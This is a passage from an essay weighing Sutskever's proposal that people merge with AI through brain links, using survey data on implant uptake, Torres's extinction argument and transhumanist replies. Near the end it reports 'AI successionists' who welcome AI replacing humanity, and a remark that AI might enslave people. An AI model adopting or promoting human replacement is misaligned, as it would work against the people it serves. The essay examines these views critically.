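In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle defends this view against Zheng and Meister, though he has a commercial interest in brain implants as head of Paradromics. He imagines a fairground game in which a screen shows a cat or a dog and the player throws a basketball into the left or the right hoop. The decision carries one bit of information. A player could say "left" and let a robot throw the ball, but would lose everything that made the game fun. He thinks people likewise want to control their own actions rather than leave them to a machine.

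This is a good reason to build better implants for paralysed people, but it is only a partial defence of Sutskever. Somebody who could experience an AI's negotiations as they happened might enjoy that more than reading the AI's report, but would have no more influence on the result.

To have influence, people need their decisions to count, and the 10-bit limit is less of an obstacle to that than it seems. Ten bits are enough to choose among 1,024 options, and a vote between two candidates takes only one. People could steer very powerful AIs with a few decisions a day about aims and limits, as long as they understood what they were choosing. This suggests that Sutskever identified the problem better than Musk did, because understanding the situation takes far more bandwidth than giving orders.

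It also weakens the case for the implant. A law could require human approval for the most important decisions and bind competitors too, so that nobody gained by cutting people out. The approval would matter only if the person understood the choice. Nobody needs surgery if a good explanation on a screen is enough for that. But if the choice is too hard for any human brain to follow, connecting the brain to an AI will help only if the link also changes how that brain thinks.

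## Whether people would choose it freely and remain human

Agreeing to a link that changes how you think is a major decision. In March and October 2023, Sutskever said that people would "choose" to become part AI. In November 2025 he left that word out and spoke of what follows "if people become part-AI". By then he also thought that anyone who only read an AI's reports was no longer a participant. If people need brain surgery to keep a say in the world, their choice is free only in the sense that nobody physically forces them.

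### Choosing under pressure

Suppose ten lawyers are competing for one partnership, and one of them has an AI link implanted that lets her absorb a case file in a minute. The other nine may not want surgery, but they can guess that she will win if they don't have it too. If they all get the link, each lawyer is back to a one-in-ten chance, and nine of them have had an operation they did not want.

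Sutskever was aware of this kind of pressure, since he was discussing natural selection when he brought up the brain link in July 2023. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, quoted by Torres, was blunter, warning that people who choose not to upgrade themselves "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". In Lifeboat Foundation's *Most people are too scared to use brain chips and synthetic blood*, a blogger commenting on a survey of more than 4,700 Americans calls enhancement an individual choice, then predicts in the next sentence that people will one day need it to compete.

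Ordinary AI tools may already have some of this effect. After the March 2023 podcast, one reader wrote on a forum that Sutskever's hope for people who are free to make their own mistakes did not fit the AI products then coming onto the market. The reader argued that people would soon have to check their plans with ChatGPT and write code with Copilot because these tools would make fewer mistakes than people did. Similarly, an undergraduate told Torres that nearly everyone in his pre-medical cohort uses AI for most coursework, which leaves more time for internships. This is only one student's account, but it suggests that a classmate who refused to use AI would have less time for internships than the others.

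In November 2021, Pew Research Center (2022) asked 5,107 US adults to imagine that brain chips for faster thinking had become widespread. Sixty per cent thought most people would feel pressure to get one.

A technology can be good even if people feel pressure to adopt it. Children get no say in whether they learn to read, and adults who can't read are shut out of most jobs, yet hardly anyone resents having learned. The lawyers' clients would gain from faster work even if the lawyers only kept pace with each other. Among Pew's respondents, 62% thought the chips would probably or definitely make people more productive at work, and 59% expected more innovation.

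But the maker of a brain link could raise its price or change how it works overnight, which no company can do to a person's ability to read. A link might also change what its owner values, so that they end up pleased with a trade-off they would once have refused. Their satisfaction would then be weaker evidence that they benefited than a reader's gratitude for being able to read.

For refusal to remain a real option, people without a link would need an income that did not depend on outcompeting people with one, and a vote on questions they could still understand. People who had chosen a link would need to be able to switch the device off without losing skills or memories they had come to rely on.

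The law could help with some of this. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* notes that some US states have banned employers from requiring implants. Under such a ban, a law firm can't make its staff get implants, but it can still promote whoever works fastest. A stricter law could stop firms from rewarding the advantage implants give, but the faster work would then be lost.

If all these conditions held, people could refuse a link most safely, because they would still be participants without one. Sutskever's 2025 reason for getting one would also mostly disappear.

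### Whether many people want it

Pew also asked the 5,107 respondents whether they would "personally want a computer chip implant in the brain" that let them "far more quickly and accurately process information". Six per cent said they definitely would, 14% said they probably would, and half said they definitely would not.

Pew had asked a similar question by mail in March 2016, and 32% wanted an implant (Pew Research Center, *Public opinion on the future use of brain implants*, 2016). UPI (2016) gives the survey's margin of error as 2.2 percentage points. The fall to 20% may be partly due to the wording, since the 2016 text mentioned doctors and sick patients before healthy people.

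*Computer chip technology* (Simeon, 2024) reports a YouGov poll in 17 markets, where willingness ranged from 11% in Britain and the United States to 38% in India, though the Indian sample was urban. *Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces* (El-Osta, Al Ammouri and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 806 people in the UK, mostly members of an online research panel.

| Survey | When | Who answered | What they would want or consider | Yes | No |
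|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | March 2016 | Over 4,700 US adults | An implant for much better concentration and information processing | 32% | 66% |
| Pew Research Center | November 2021 | 5,107 US adults | A chip for much faster and more accurate information processing | 20% | 78% |
| El-Osta and colleagues | December 2023 to March 2024 | 806 UK adults | An implant to improve memory, attention and so on | 13% | 45% rejected any device, even without surgery |
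| Simeon | February 2024 | 500 to 2,002 adults in each market | A chip in the brain, purpose unstated | 20% overall, 11% in the US | 76% in the US |

None of these surveys asked about joining one's mind to an AI, and 62% of Pew's 2021 respondents had heard nothing about chips for faster thinking, so the answers are first reactions to a rough description. They are still consistent with Sutskever's remark that many people may choose to become part AI, since a fifth of American adults is more than 50 million people. But they make it hard to believe that nearly everyone would join willingly, as his 2025 proposal seems to require.

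Pew's surveys also bear on Sutskever's only plain forecast in the October remark, that the idea would come to seem less crazy. In 2016, 46% of respondents thought such an implant was no different from other ways people try to better themselves. In 2021, 35% thought so, and 63% called it meddling with nature. The question's wording changed and five years is a short time, but these figures show no sign of people getting used to the idea.

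The press made the public sound keener than it was. The headline of Fortune's *Most people say they’re cool with having chips implanted in their brains* (2022) adds that this holds only if people can turn the chips off. But Pew had asked whether an off switch would make the chips "more acceptable", and the 59% who agreed may still not want a chip.

Many people object mainly to surgery or to what the device is for. In the UK survey, 390 people would consider a device outside the skull to sharpen their minds, nearly four times as many as would consider an implant for the same purpose. For complete paralysis, 632 would consider an implant. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that 39% of 500 US consumers were interested in devices that sense brain activity from outside to help with sleep, focus or mood, according to EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices*.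 But a headband that tracks sleep is very different from one that gives the wearer information from an AI.

Moral judgments seem to account for much of the difference between people's willingness to use a brain link for medicine and for enhancement. Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Volkswagen, ran experiments with 1,142 and 1,201 people in Germany for *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation*. They varied what a brain link was for and who used it. In the statistical analysis, these differences affected participants' own willingness to use a link only through whether they thought it was morally right. If moral judgments matter this much, making the operation safer may win over fewer people than engineers hope.

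### Torres's extinction argument

Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, objects that merging would leave no humans. Their essay in The Nation is aimed at Altman rather than Sutskever and treats merging mainly as uploading. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* gives the fullest version of the argument.

Torres starts from Altman's proposal that people and machines avoid conflict by becoming one team. A superintelligence cannot become a biological human, so humans would have to become digital. But digital people would be a new species, without bodies or aging, and Torres expects them to merge into a single "hive mind". Our species would therefore end whether superintelligence killed it or people uploaded themselves to avoid that. Torres also argues that most people would not get the chance to upload, because the billionaires who controlled the technology would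 keep it for themselves.

Truthdig's step from one team to one species is weak. Altman asked for a team whose members all care about each other's well-being, and different species can form one, as a shepherd and a dog do. He also gave two examples of merging, electrodes in the brain and friendship with a chatbot. Truthdig dismisses the friendship as no true merge but doesn't address the electrodes. Its argument is stronger on Altman's own wish to be uploaded.

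The claim about billionaires is also hard to reconcile with the claim about extinction. If only a few thousand people upload themselves, billions of biological humans remain, and something else would have to kill them. Torres writes that by Altman's own account they will be enslaved and then eliminated. But Altman told The New Yorker that without a merge, either people would enslave the AI or it would enslave them. He did not say that merged people would enslave or eliminate everyone else. They might, but the cause would then be a small group with too much power, which is dangerous whether or not its members have bodies.

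### A living person with a link

Noland Arbaugh is still a member of the human species, with the same DNA he had before surgeons put a Neuralink implant in his head. Torres would presumably agree, since they count pacemakers, cochlear implants and electrodes for Parkinson's disease among technologies that leave people human. A much better implant might change a person's mind a great deal, but it would not by itself create a new species, so the extinction argument does not apply to the brain link that Sutskever described.

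Torres's argument about personal identity in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025) applies to uploaded minds, not to people with implants. Torres points out that anyone could copy an uploaded mind as easily as a file. If both copies were you and one of them died, you would be alive and dead at once, which is absurd, so Torres concludes that an upload is not you. Someone with an implant still has their original brain, and nobody has copied it.

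The worry about the hive mind still partly applies. If millions of people were linked to copies of the same AI, they would all receive the same understanding of a war or an election, and might come to think alike without anyone uploading anything. In the UK survey, 246 of the 806 respondents expressed a related fear, saying that concern about a change in their personality would put them off an implant.

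Torres's argument about unequal access applies most directly here. Two-thirds of the UK respondents said the cost would put them off, and 57% of Pew's respondents thought widespread brain chips would widen the gap between richer and poorer Americans. AI companies do have good reason to sell to everybody, and Torres puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million. But an app can reach that many people in a few years, and implants would take longer because each one needs a surgeon. The first people to get them would probably be rich, and they might have years to write the rules for everyone else. That would also defeat Sutskever's purpose, because his answer works only if people in general can take part.

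### The transhumanist reply

Transhumanists want people to use technology to live much longer, think better and perhaps eventually upload their minds. They hold that a person is a pattern of memories, character and aims that can survive a change in its physical material. A woman of seventy has little in common with the girl she was at five, but nobody thinks the girl died. Nick Bostrom compared becoming posthuman to growing up in the title of his 2008 essay "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up".

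The roboticist Hans Moravec extended the idea to the brain in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He imagined a robot surgeon replacing a patient's brain, one thin layer at a time, with a computer that does the same job, while the patient stays awake and talks. If the patient notices no difference at any point, it is hard to say when they died. No second copy exists during the operation either, so Torres's objection to copies has less force.

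Transhumanists can say much the same about the species. Modern humans descend from earlier species that no longer exist, and few people regard that as a tragedy. Torres distinguishes "terminal" extinction, in which our species dies out, from "final" extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Torres accuses their opponents of caring only about the final kind while using the word "humanity" to include whatever replaces us. That complaint about the word is fair, but a transhumanist can give up the word and say openly that the species may end, as long as its members go on living. The two sides then disagree about whether a species matters apart from its members.

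But gradual change does not guarantee that a person survives. Dementia is gradual, and families often feel they have lost someone who is still alive. Moravec's patient survives, if he does, because each new part does what the old one did. Sutskever's link is supposed to change what a person understands. For the person to survive that, their memories, attachments and values would have to stay mostly intact, and nobody knows whether they could.

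### Replacing humanity

Some people in AI think it would be fine if machines took over. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls them "AI successionists" and describes a symposium in New York on building a "worthy successor" to humankind. A researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that people don't need to survive, because AIs trained on human writing would carry on the human spirit. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* quotes Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher, as saying it would be OK for people to go if they were really holding the universe back. The technologist Jaron Lanier, also quoted there, thinks few people believe this, but that those who do hold influential positions.

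Torres calls both this view and Altman's "pro-extinctionist", but the label obscures a difference that most people would care about. Transhumanists hope to see the future themselves, while successionists can accept one with no people in it.

Judging by his own words, Sutskever is not a successionist. In March 2023 he hoped for many "descendants of human beings" living happy lives, and in 2025 he wanted the first superintelligences to care about people. Neuralink++ is also meant to keep people involved, so someone content to hand the world to AI would have no use for it. One of his ideas could still lead to the outcome successionists want, though he offered it as a way to make AI kind. He suggested that an AI might more easily learn to care about all sentient life than about humans alone, since it would be sentient itself, and humans could end up a small minority of those it cared about.

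He is closer to the transhumanists. He was tempted to expand his own mind, and the word "descendants" could include beings quite unlike us. But he also hoped that these descendants would be "free to do as they see fit". Some of them would presumably choose to keep AI out of their heads, and he did not explain in his 2025 answer how those people would remain participants.
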